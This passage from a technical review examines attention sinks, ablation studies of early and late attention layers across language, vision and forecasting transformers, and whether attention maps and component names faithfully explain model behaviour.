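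These sinks also differ a good deal from start tokens. Even in layer 12, where attention was most concentrated, the top token received only about 9.5% of it. Almost all of the sinks were in the text part of the sequence, they were hardly ever at the first position, and some may have been meaningful words. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model could do without its start token.

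### Does the sink pass anything on?

If a sink's value vector is close to zero, heads that attend to it receive almost nothing from it. Several papers nevertheless argue that sinks supply something useful. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, describe a mechanism they call "catch, tag, and release", in which a sink labels the tokens that attend to it so that later layers can find them again. They propose this mechanism for sinks that appear later in a text, and accept that the first token may only switch heads off.

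Their example task is to average the numbers that come after a separator. For the sequence 4, 9, [SEP], 2, 6, the answer is 4. Each number *x* starts as the vector (*x*, −1), and the separator could start as (0, −100). A two-layer network can then proceed like this:

1. **Catch.** The 2 and the 6 give nearly all their attention to the separator. Its score is 100, and no other token's score is above 55.
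2. **Tag.** The first layer adds the separator's value vector, (0, 100), to both. They become (2, 99) and (6, 99), while the earlier numbers become (4, 0) and (9, 0).
3. **Release.** The second layer attends only to tokens with a large second coordinate, divides its attention equally between them and averages their first coordinates.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this works exactly in the limit as the tag grows towards infinity. They also claim in their abstract that such tasks *necessitate* the mechanism, but the theorem shows only that it is sufficient.

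In the language model Phi-3 Medium, one head in an early layer has two sinks. Its outputs formed clusters according to which sink a token had attended to, and similar clusters were still visible at layer 17. This shows that tokens carry a tag identifying their sink, but not that later layers use it. For causal evidence, researchers compared three ways of pruning half the model's weights, one of which keeps a "low-rank" component of each weight matrix. Deleting that component in one layer removed a head's sinks. The three pruned models had similar MMLU accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples, but as the number of examples increased, the model with the low-rank components became more accurate than the other two.

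Tags might help a model keep the examples apart, as they suggest. But the pruning methods change weights throughout the network, so the three models differ in much more than their attention sinks.

A start token could in principle act as a tag too. Its vector is the same for every text, but tokens differ in how much attention they give it, so the amount of the vector each token receives could mark that token for later layers. The mark would be faint if the start token's value vector is tiny.

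Yoo and colleagues suggest instead that the sink provides a shared bias by adding nearly the same vector to most tokens. They tested this by rotating the heads' outputs, without changing the outputs' length, towards the sink's value vector at other tokens. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points on three parts of a benchmark. The gain is small, and improving accuracy by strengthening the bias doesn't show that the model was using the bias it already had.

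*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that sinks control scale. In softmax, one very high score shrinks every other token's weight. Something similar happens in RMSNorm, a normalisation step that divides a vector by its typical size:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_k = \frac{x_k}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}} ,$$

leaving out the learned scale. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) stays as it is, but in (1, 1, 1, 19) the large number shrinks each of the others to about 0.10. The paper uses the term "residual sink" for a coordinate of the residual stream that is very large across tokens.

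The researchers compared the two kinds of sink by running the same texts through several released models and recording attention and activations, without modifying the models. GPT-OSS has learned sinks built into its softmax, so its heads don't need a real token as a sink. It had no attention sinks on real tokens, but it still had residual sinks. We would expect this if each kind of sink rescales a different step, although the models also differ in other ways. On this account, a head that points at the first token is reducing its own output, which agrees with the gate formula in the previous section and doesn't require the token to carry any content.

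Zhu and colleagues added content to the start token to see whether the model could use it. They changed only the attention mask, letting the start token attend to all the other tokens at a single layer while the model processed the prompt. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, they could then use the token's vector to identify the right prompt among 500 up to 97% of the time.

With step-by-step prompting, changing the mask also raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on four text benchmarks from 56.2 to 60.9. Some of that gain only offsets the effect of the prompt, which had lowered the model's scores on three of the benchmarks. Using the better of step-by-step and direct prompting for each benchmark would have given 59.7 without changing the mask. Zhu and colleagues also chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data.

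An ordinary start token holds no information about the prompt, so the experiment shows only what one can be made to carry. It is also unclear whether the new content caused the improvement. The change reduced attention to the start token by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and by 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, leaving more for the rest of the prompt. Llama improved more despite the smaller shift, which suggests that attention alone doesn't explain the improvement. Replacing the summary with one from an unrelated prompt would help separate the two effects, because accuracy should drop if later tokens use the summary's content.

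## Is attention in the early layers needed?

Whether the early layers need attention depends on the type of model. Trained language models rely heavily on attention in their first layer and much less in their last third. Image classifiers can learn to do without several early attention layers, and some forecasting models hardly use attention in any layer.

### What early heads attend to

In a transformer, every token can attend to every other from the first layer, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some early heads in vision transformers attend mainly to nearby patches. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, cite a similar pattern in language models, where lower layers attend locally and deeper layers attend more to the first tokens.

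In models that answer questions about images, early attention also depends little on the question. *Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) compares two questions about different objects in the same picture. At layer 7, the model still attended to similar image tokens for both questions. Middle layers separated the two objects best, and later layers separated them less clearly.

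An attention pattern that looks uninteresting can still be useful. A head that always attends to the previous token can combine "New" with "York", and a head that spreads its attention evenly adds an average of the whole text.

*Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (2026) provides a test of this. In one layer at a time, each query attended to a single key, drawn at random according to the attention weights. If the head draws token *J*, the expected squared error in its output is

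$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert v_J - \sum_j A_j v_j \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_j A_j \lVert v_j\rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_j A_j v_j \Big\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose a head picks one token at random, with probabilities given by its attention weights, and adds that token's value vector instead of averaging over all the tokens. If the head gives one token 99% of its attention, little changes, because it usually picks that token. The change is larger if the head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens. When their value vectors are unrelated and have length 1, averaging adds a vector about 0.1 long, while picking one token adds a vector of length 1.

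Llama 8B was extremely sensitive to this change in its first layer, and less so in every other layer. The paper links this to earlier findings of diffuse attention in shallow layers. The result shows that later layers respond strongly to what the first layer adds, though noise from the random draw may cause some of the harm. In DeepSeek 7B, which has 28 layers, the sensitive layers were 12 to 18, and the change did little harm in the early layers.

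### Image classifiers can learn to replace it

Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, trained a small eight-layer vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. They then made the attention weights in some layers equal for all tokens, without retraining.

| Layers with equal attention weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.8% |
| 1 and 2 | 88.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 84.4% |
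| 5 and 6 | 73.2% |
| 7 and 8 | 75.0% |
| 1 to 4 | 82.1% |
| 5 to 8 | 44.2% |

The paper concludes that the first four layers mainly use their feed-forward networks. The experiment supports the narrower claim that *choosing* what to attend to matters less in those layers. Equal weights still give every patch an average of the whole image. Removing attention altogether produced the same trend but lower accuracy.

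Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner*, removed some of the 12 attention layers in DeiT-B. They gradually scaled the output of those layers down to zero over the course of 300 passes through ImageNet, while the rest of the network adapted. They compared removing the earliest layers with removing the set whose removal least changed the spread of the final features.

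| Attention layers removed | From the front | Chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 3 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| 5 | 80.8% | 81.8% |
| 6 | 79.8% | 81.5% |
| 7 | 77.6% | 81.0% |

Early layers are easier to replace than late ones. Removing the first six layers lowered performance by 2 percentage points, while removing six at random lowered it by about 7. The five layers the method selected were 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7.

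When Lin and colleagues switched off those five layers without retraining, accuracy was only 67.3%. Retraining brought it back to 81.8%. The original network therefore used its early attention, but training could replace it. The replacement was less complete for segmentation, where removing 40% of attention layers from a pretrained network lowered the ADE20K score from 47.0 to 46.2.

An image classifier can even work without any attention, as long as something else moves information between patches. *Pay Attention to MLPs* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2021) replaced attention with learned mixing weights that stay the same for every image, and matched DeiT's accuracy. A convolution is a more restricted form of this fixed mixing, because it combines only neighbouring positions.

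One result suggests that early attention does matter. In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) removed attention from one layer of ViT-B at a time, without retraining. Removing it from the first layer reduced accuracy much more than removing it from any other layer except the last. Liang and colleagues saw almost no harm from equalising attention in the first two layers, but their network was much smaller and they kept the averaging. Li and Janson showed that zeroing a layer's output can also do damage unrelated to lost information. A trained classifier may well depend on attention in its first layer even though the task doesn't require it there.

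This is consistent with [CLS] collecting most of its information late, because patches can exchange information in the early layers, long before the network uses a summary.

### Language models need early attention more than late

Kim and colleagues ran the same test on three larger models. The table shows perplexity (lower is better).

| Model and data | Intact | Without attention in the first layer | Without attention in one later layer (average) |
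|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, Wikipedia text | 7.39 | 34.37 | 4.37 (probably an error) |
| CodeLLaMA-34B, code | 1.80 | 4.56 | 1.81 |
| LLaMA3.2-11B-Vision, image captions | 25.12 | 40.94 | 24.75 |

The 4.37 figure would mean that removing attention from a typical later layer greatly improves LLaMA2, which is hard to believe. The paper's claim that the first layer matters 7.9 times as much in that model depends on this figure. The first layer's importance is still clear from the comparison with the intact model, which doesn't use the figure.

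Attention can matter very little in the last layer. In *ShortGPT* (2024), removing attention from the last layer of Llama2-7B raised perplexity only from 7.60 to 7.65, while removing that layer's feed-forward network raised it to 12.35.

Removing single layers can hide redundancy, so tests that change many layers together are a useful complement. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, worked with four language models of 6 to 7 billion parameters and changed what the last token could read from the tokens before it. They tried four changes:

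- **Freezing.** From layer *k* on, attention read the earlier tokens' vectors as they stood at layer *k*. On questions about capital cities, models did as well as normal when this affected only the top half of the layers.
- **Noise.** They replaced the earlier tokens' vectors at layer *k* with random ones of the same length. Models coped when this happened in roughly the top 30% of layers, and often fell to chance when it happened earlier.
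- **Swapping.** In "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the swap came in the first two thirds of the layers and "Rome" if it came later.
- **Skipping.** They left out attention in every layer from *k* upwards. On three of the four tasks, the effect was similar to that of noise.

The swap is the most informative of these because it shows when the country's name has finished moving to the position where the model produces its answer. The others can't isolate the effect of early attention, since a change at an early layer also affects every layer above it.

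The results also depend on the task. On single-digit sums, skipping attention reduced the maths model's performance to chance, whichever layer the skipping started at. On a reading task, Mistral-7B matched its normal score only when freezing began after layer 30 of 32.

Researchers who shrink models have found similar redundancy. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, either removed attention layers from Mistral-7B or replaced each with a linear map, $\hat y = Wx + b$, fitted to the layer's inputs and outputs on sample text. The map's only input is a token's own vector, so it can't use information from other tokens. Their method mostly started with later layers.

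| Attention layers changed, of 32 | Average score, layers removed | Average score, linear map instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| 4 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| 8 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| 12 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| 16 | 52.9 | 58.8 |

Eight attention layers could stop moving information between tokens with almost no loss on these eight benchmarks, but sixteen could not. The inactive heads that attend to the first token may partly explain why the loss with eight layers was so small, since Sok and colleagues found most of these heads in the deeper layers.

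Many pruning studies choose which layers to remove by how little each one changes the direction of the residual stream, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output. This score can make early layers look more important because the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so an update of the same size changes its direction less in a late layer. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to a vector of length 1 gives a score of 0.29, but adding it to a vector of length 10 gives 0.005. The stable accuracy after pruning is good evidence that late attention is dispensable, but the scores alone are weaker evidence that early attention is needed.

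Qwen models fit the pattern less well. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, found that early attention layers generally had the highest scores in Llama and Mistral, but in Qwen-3 only the first layer clearly stood out. In *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026), two pruning methods removed whole layers only from layer 19 onward in Llama models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the layers they removed ranged from layer 4 to layer 23, but they still kept the very first layers.

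Measuring only accuracy may also understate what late attention does. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five models and found that the models' confidence often became a worse guide to whether they were right, even where accuracy held up. Standard methods for identifying which input words mattered also became less faithful to the model. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that attention layers matter more in models that turn a text into one vector for search than in models that generate text, though later layers were still easier to remove.

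All these experiments start from a trained model. *ShishuLM* (2025) instead trained small models without attention in their top layers, and added feed-forward layers to make up for the lost parameters. Models that kept two thirds of their attention layers matched the originals, but performance dropped markedly when they kept fewer than about half. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also cite earlier experiments that trained transformers with their attention and feed-forward layers in different orders. Models with more attention in the bottom half and more feed-forward layers in the top half tended to work better.

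It is less certain that language models need early attention in principle. None of these studies removed only the early attention layers from a large language model and then retrained it, as Lin and colleagues did for images. Liu, Dai and colleagues used fixed mixing and matched a transformer's perplexity at predicting hidden words. Content-based attention therefore isn't always necessary for that kind of training, but their result doesn't cover models that generate text.

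### What does the first layer supply?

Before the first attention layer, a token's vector holds only the token itself and perhaps its position. The first layer gives the feed-forward networks their first information about context, and Kim and colleagues tested whether later layers benefit from seeing it again. Normally, layer *i*'s feed-forward network receives the residual stream $X_i$ plus that layer's own attention output $A_i$. They changed its input to use the first layer's output $A_1$:

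$$\mathrm{LN}(X_i + A_i) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{LN}(X_i) + \mathrm{LN}(A_1).$$

Every layer still computes attention and adds it to the residual stream, but the layer's feed-forward network no longer depends on the result. Several versions of a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters were trained.

| Attention output given directly to each feed-forward network | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Current layer's (the usual design) | 17.75 |
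| First layer's | 17.55 |
| Current layer's and first layer's | 17.24 |
| Current layer's, normalised separately | 21.34 |
| None after the first layer | 17.98 |

Cutting the direct connection hurt performance only slightly, and supplying the first layer's output more than made up for the loss. The benefit was larger in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where perplexity fell from 14.72 to 14.23. This is good evidence that the first layer's output stays useful in later layers. It doesn't show that one attention layer is enough, because the later ones were still running. Kim and colleagues could train each design only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

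Kobyzev and colleagues changed the attention formula in only some layers. The new formula averages several sets of attention scores before softmax, to reduce what they regard as noise. In models with 125 million parameters, the average benchmark score was 39.8 with ordinary attention, 40.6 with the new formula in the top half of the layers, and 39.0 with it in the bottom half. Early layers may therefore need the ordinary formula more, but the differences are small and every layer still had attention.

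The first layer may also matter for a reason unrelated to content. Peng and colleagues traced the attention sink in Llama-3.1-8B back to the first attention layer's output, so removing that layer could prevent later heads from idling. Kim and colleagues didn't check for this.

An example in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) shows how much such a structural role can matter. Removing all but one of the identified components of a third-layer attention output lowered the probability of the right token only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining component, which acts like a constant and seems to set the typical size of later activations, essentially destroyed the prediction. Replacing the first layer's output with its average at each position, rather than with zero, would help separate the two explanations for the large losses in Llama.

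### Forecasting models that hardly use attention

The clearest reported case of unused attention comes from models that predict future values of a series, such as temperature or electricity use. One such model, PatchTST, splits the past values into short stretches and treats each as a token. Liang and colleagues trained it with fixed attention weights, and ran a similar comparison on Timer, a larger model pretrained on many series. The table shows squared error, so lower is better.

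| Model and data | Ordinary attention | Each token attends only to itself | Attention output set to zero | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, transformer temperature (ETTh1) | 0.404 | 0.381 | 0.384 | 0.392 |
| PatchTST, weather | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.154 |
| Timer, electricity use | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| Timer, road traffic | 0.350 | 0.397 | 0.394 | 0.358 |

PatchTST did slightly better without attention. Three more tests gave the same picture:

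- In an already trained model, replacing the attention weights with equal or random ones barely changed the error, while similar disturbances to the feed-forward networks raised it sharply.
- Lengthening the stretches until the whole input was a single token, which leaves attention nothing to choose between, made little difference.
- Deleting the position vectors left PatchTST's error at 0.142. The same change cut the small vision transformer's accuracy from 89.8% to 32.4%.

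PatchTST might not need attention on these data, because its final linear layer receives every token at a fixed position and can combine them itself. Liang and colleagues therefore built an artificial series in which attention should help. The series was a sine wave with a bump added every 80 steps, and each bump's height depended on the previous bump. The model attended no more to the stretches containing bumps than to the others, and it often predicted the wrong height.

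They blame the embedding, the step that turns each stretch of input into a vector. The embedding is usually a linear map $E$, and attention applies another linear map $W_Q$ to get its queries. Since $W_Q(Ex) = (W_Q E)x$, the two maps are equivalent to a single linear map, leaving aside position vectors. Freezing the embedding at its random starting values hardly affected the error. On this account, the tokens never reach a form that attention can meaningfully compare.

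The explanation is incomplete, as Liang and colleagues partly acknowledge. Vision transformers also start with a linear embedding, yet they learn to use attention. Nonlinear embeddings didn't help PatchTST either. With one, the error on weather data was 0.154 with ordinary attention and 0.155 with equal weights. Liang and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that each token starts with too little information. PatchTST expands 16 numbers into 128, whereas a standard vision transformer starts from 768 pixel values.

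The finding doesn't extend to every forecasting model. Timer's error on electricity and traffic data rose by 13% to 16% when its attention output was set to zero, but by only about 2% when its attention weights were equal. Timer seems to need information from other tokens, but not a precise weighting of them. The error of Lag-Llama, another pretrained model, rose from 0.015 to 0.115 on exchange rates when each token could attend only to itself. The paper's appendix also gives identical results for PatchTST and a different model, iTransformer. At least one set is probably a copying mistake, so the evidence is strongest for PatchTST.

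## Can attention maps and component names be trusted as explanations?

An attention map plots how much attention [CLS] gives to each patch in the last layer, and researchers often use it to show which parts of an image a model relied on. The patches supply almost everything that attention adds to [CLS] at that layer in the small and base versions of DINOv2, but not in the two larger versions, even when the map looks clean. Component names are similarly unreliable, because designers name parts for what they expect them to do.

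### The assumption behind the map

Reading a map this way assumes that the network's global output is a weighted average of the final patch features, which Lappe and Giese call the patch integration assumption.

The architecture gives [CLS] other sources. In the last layer it can also attend to registers and to itself, and a skip connection adds the vector it already had:

$$x_{\text{CLS}}^{\text{new}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i}_{\text{patch contribution}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{\text{register contribution}} + a_{\text{CLS}} v_{\text{CLS}} + \underbrace{x_{\text{CLS}}}_{\text{skip contribution}}$$

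Here $a$ is the attention that [CLS] gives a token and $v$ is that token's value vector. The formula leaves out normalisation, the output matrix and the feed-forward step that follows.

An attention map shows only the weights in the patch contribution. If the plotting software scales the colours to the brightest patch, the picture looks the same whether the patches together received 95% of the attention or 5%.

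### Four sizes of DINOv2

Lappe and Giese tested the assumption on the four released DINOv2 models with registers. They first measured how [CLS] divides its last-layer attention between patches and registers on COCO photographs. Most of it went to patches in the small and base models, but registers received a much larger share in the large and giant models. In the giant model, the split also varied a lot between images, and for some images the patches received almost no attention.

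Attention shares could mislead here, because registers might have short value vectors or repeat what the patches supply. So they cut off one source at a time. Setting the attention to registers to zero left an output built from the patches, and setting the attention to patches to zero left one built from the registers. They compared both with the normal output of the attention step, using a measure called centred kernel alignment:

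$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}} .$$

*X* and *Y* each hold one vector per image, shifted so that the vectors average to zero, and $XX^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of images. The score is 1 if both sets have the same pattern of similarities between images, even if one set is a rotated copy of the other.

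In the small and base models, the patch-only output matched the normal output almost perfectly. The match became much worse as the models got larger, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the normal one.

They also trained a classifier on the normal output, using one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then tested it on one new image per class, giving it only the patch part or only the register part, and counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the top five. Accuracy was poor for the large and giant models when the classifier received only the patch part.

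Lappe and Giese slightly overstate their results when they conclude that these models don't extract class information from the patches at the last layer. The classifier was trained on complete outputs, so it could fail on the patch part even if that part encoded the class in other directions. The CKA result makes this less likely, since CKA is unaffected by a simple rotation, but its score depends mostly on the directions that vary most between images. Training a new classifier on the patch part alone would be a fairer test of what information that part holds. The evidence that the patch part doesn't represent the output is much stronger.

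Registers can only account for the output if they differ between images, which they can do even when their cosine similarity is close to 1. In the giant model, the register with the longest vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann had found the same for high-norm patches in *SINDER* (2024), and concluded that those tokens don't depend on the image. But a few huge coordinates can hide real differences. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9999, which falls to 0.5 if the first coordinate of each shrinks to 1. The normalisation step before attention shrinks the registers' huge coordinates in much the same way, so later steps can use the parts that differ.

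The assumption still fails in the giant model without registers, because [CLS] can carry a summary forward by itself. Lappe and Giese repeated the analysis on the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers, and compared the lengths of the patch and skip contributions.

| DINOv2 model | Parameters | With registers: does the patch part match the output? | Without registers: what makes up the final [CLS]? |
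|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | almost perfectly | patches and skip; direction changes sharply in the last layer |
| Base | 86 million | almost perfectly | patches and skip; direction changes sharply in the last layer |
| Large | 300 million | poorly | patches and skip; direction changes sharply in the last layer |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | very poorly | mostly skip; almost final one layer earlier |

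The swapping and shuffling experiments on [CLS] used base-size networks, where the token can gather its summary information at the end of the network. The giant model seems to complete this summary earlier. Part of the evidence is another cosine similarity, which a few large coordinates could inflate, but patches alone also reproduced the output poorly in the CKA test on the larger models.

Lappe and Giese suspect that very large networks have more capacity than their training objective needs and can therefore complete the image-level task before the last layer. This is a reasonable guess more than a finding, because all four models belong to one family.

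The giant model may still use most of the picture, because registers and [CLS] got their information from patches in earlier layers. A patch that looks dark in a last-layer map could matter a great deal if a register attended to it halfway through the network.

### A clean map can be the wrong map

In one example image, the giant model with registers produced a tidy attention map, without the bright background spots seen in the version without registers. Lappe and Giese summed the patch features, weighted by that map, and compared the result with the layer's total attention output. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092. They say the gap is not this extreme for every image. Perpendicular vectors can still encode some of the same information, but anyone using this map to explain the output would be describing a part of it that points in an unrelated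 direction.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. A *plausible* explanation makes sense to people who know the subject, while a *faithful* one correctly identifies what the model used, so that removing the parts it picks out harms performance accordingly. Clean attention maps are more plausible than speckled ones, but testing whether they are also more faithful requires intervening on the model.

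The usual scores for attention maps mostly measure plausibility. Ma and colleagues outlined the main object by keeping every patch with above-average attention in the last layer, then measured the overlap with the true outline. Registers raised this score from 0.474 to 0.614 in the giant DINOv2 model but lowered it from 0.552 to 0.520 in the large model. Lappe and Giese found the weakest connection between the patches and the output in the giant model, even though registers improved its score.

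### An older dispute about attention in text models

Researchers had argued over much the same problem in 2019, mainly about recurrent networks that classify texts. These networks process the words in order and then use one attention layer to combine the resulting vectors. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures, which estimate how strongly the output responds to each word. They could also replace a trained network's attention weights with very different ones and get an equivalent prediction. They argued that when two incompatible attention maps lead to the same prediction, neither explains it.

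Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their replacement experiment, which detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review in Jain and Wallace's data has 179 words, and the classifier combines them into a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

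They began by checking whether the tasks needed attention at all. A classifier of business and world news scored 0.960 with equal weights for every word and 0.964 with learned attention. The score is F1, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, the scores were 0.706 and 0.775. They then dropped the news tasks from further tests, since attention can't explain much where the model doesn't need it.

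Next, they trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention. For each text, the training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where TVD is the distance between the two networks' predictions $\hat y$, KL is a measure of how far apart their attention weights $\alpha$ are, and λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. This is harder than changing one text at a time, because the same network has to produce all the weights. It still worked. On film reviews, a network with clearly different attention scored 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902. The weights differed less than in the earlier experiment, though.

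Finally, they gave fixed word weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context.

| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
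| Imitating network's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original attention weights helped a second classifier more than the imitator's did, so ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words. But weights that help a second classifier don't necessarily show what the first one relied on, just as a successful probe doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe finds. Both sides were partly right, since trained attention isn't arbitrary but different sets of weights can produce the same prediction.

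Later researchers have improved on raw attention weights. Serrano and Smith removed words to see how quickly a prediction changed, and found that attention combined with its gradient ranked the words better than attention alone, as *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) recounts. Kobayashi and colleagues took the length of the value vectors into account. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a more basic objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should try to make attention work as an explanation when methods designed to measure a word's importance already exist.

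Attention rollout, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as one of two standard methods for transformers, follows attention back through all the layers:

$$\tilde A^{L} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}.$$

$A^{(\ell)}$ contains the attention weights in layer ℓ, and the identity matrix *I* represents the skip connection. Suppose [CLS] gives 60% of its last-layer attention to registers and 40% to patches. Rollout assigns 0.5 to the vector [CLS] already had, 0.3 to the registers and 0.2 to the patches. It then traces the registers' share back to the patches they attended to earlier, which the last-layer map leaves out. But rollout always gives the skip connection half the weight, whereas in the giant DINOv2 model the skip connection contributes far more than the patches. Rollout also ignores the length of the value vectors, so it would assign a large share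 to an attention sink that adds almost nothing.

Researchers have no general answer yet. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested, and points out that most of the early tests used classifiers, not models that generate text. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work arguing that the answer depends heavily on the task. It does seem settled that the weights alone can't establish a faithful explanation, and that establishing one requires intervening on the model.

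### Three senses of "function"

The word "function" causes similar trouble for component names. Someone who says that the function of [CLS] is to gather evidence could mean that designers intended it to, that training favoured networks in which it did, or that it does so now, and one of these can be true when another is false.

Philosophers define function in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Karen Neander's view that a designer gives an artifact its function by choosing it for an effect, even if the designer only hopes that it will work. In biology, "selected effects" accounts define a trait's function as the effect that explains, through natural selection, why the trait exists. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, whatever its history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's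 *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), his account implies that a heart that can't pump enough blood doesn't have that function, so it isn't malfunctioning.

Biologists also have a word for parts that change jobs. In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) complained that their colleagues confused a feature's current use with the use natural selection had built it for. They used "exaptation" for features that arose for another reason, or for none, and later became useful. For example, feathers may have spread because they helped in mating displays, then kept animals warm, and later served for flight.

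Training resembles selection closely enough for this to be useful. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that a weight configuration's function depends on its role in reducing the training loss, but notes that training, unlike random mutation, adjusts weights in the direction that lowers the loss. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists the designers' intentions as only one possible source of purpose for an AI system's internal states, and says it is far from obvious which source is the right one.

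| Part | What designers intended | What training probably favoured | What it does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] in a classifier | gather evidence layer by layer | a final vector that the classifier can use | determines the output at the end; its earlier contents are replaceable |
| High-norm background patch in OpenCLIP | describe its own square | uncertain, since the objective uses only [CLS] | gives attention heads a fixed target |
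| Start token in many language models | mark where the text begins | an easy way for a head to add nothing | keeps heads idle when no other token matches |

Only the designers' sense makes the early [CLS] look like a failure, since training never required gradual gathering.

The background patches in DINOv2 fit the idea of exaptation fairly closely. Their long vectors appeared only partway through training, so before that the patches probably encoded their own squares of the image. The start token fits less well because it never had another job inside the network. It has been repurposed only relative to what its designers intended.

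A part could also have helped earlier in training but do nothing now. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change as they learn, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that structures which look important may be vestigial. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* compares such parts to the human tailbone, and other parts to junk DNA, which she treats as a side effect. Most experiments on [CLS], registers and sinks start from a finished network, so they can't show whether an unused part was once useful. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the ablation on copies of the network saved during training.

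Even a part's present function can be hard to establish. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the bird's singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that the region feeds into, so its effect doesn't show what the region itself does. Zeroing the register neurons in OpenCLIP had a similar problem because it also removed the attention heads' fixed target.

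### What role names are good for

The names are still worth keeping, because a name such as "classification token" suggests what to test. The patch integration assumption, for example, was specific enough for Lappe and Giese to split the output into parts, cut them off and find the model sizes where the assumption fails. Darcet and colleagues' idea of registers as storage led to an equally clear prediction, which held up when they added the registers. The history of biology is also somewhat encouraging, since William Harvey worked out what the heart does two centuries before anyone could explain it by natural selection.

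Component names are also often accurate in the last layers, where the training objective acts directly on the named component. The shuffling experiments confirmed that the final [CLS] is the readout when the classifier has no other input. In the small and base DINOv2 models, the last layer combines patches much as the textbook account describes. Names are less reliable in the middle of the network, where many arrangements can produce the same output.

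*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that neurons, parameters and attention heads often don't correspond neatly to functional roles. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a good description of a component covers both what activates it and what happens as a result. The name "register" describes neither. For the giant DINOv2 model, a fuller description would be "a token that collects image-wide information before the last layer and supplies much of what [CLS] takes in at that layer". It took several experiments to learn this, and it isn't true of the small model.

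### Changing the model to fit the map

Lappe and Giese propose building vision models without registers and without a [CLS] token in the hidden layers. A single summary vector would gather information from the patches at the end, much as in attention pooling. The patch integration assumption would then hold by design.

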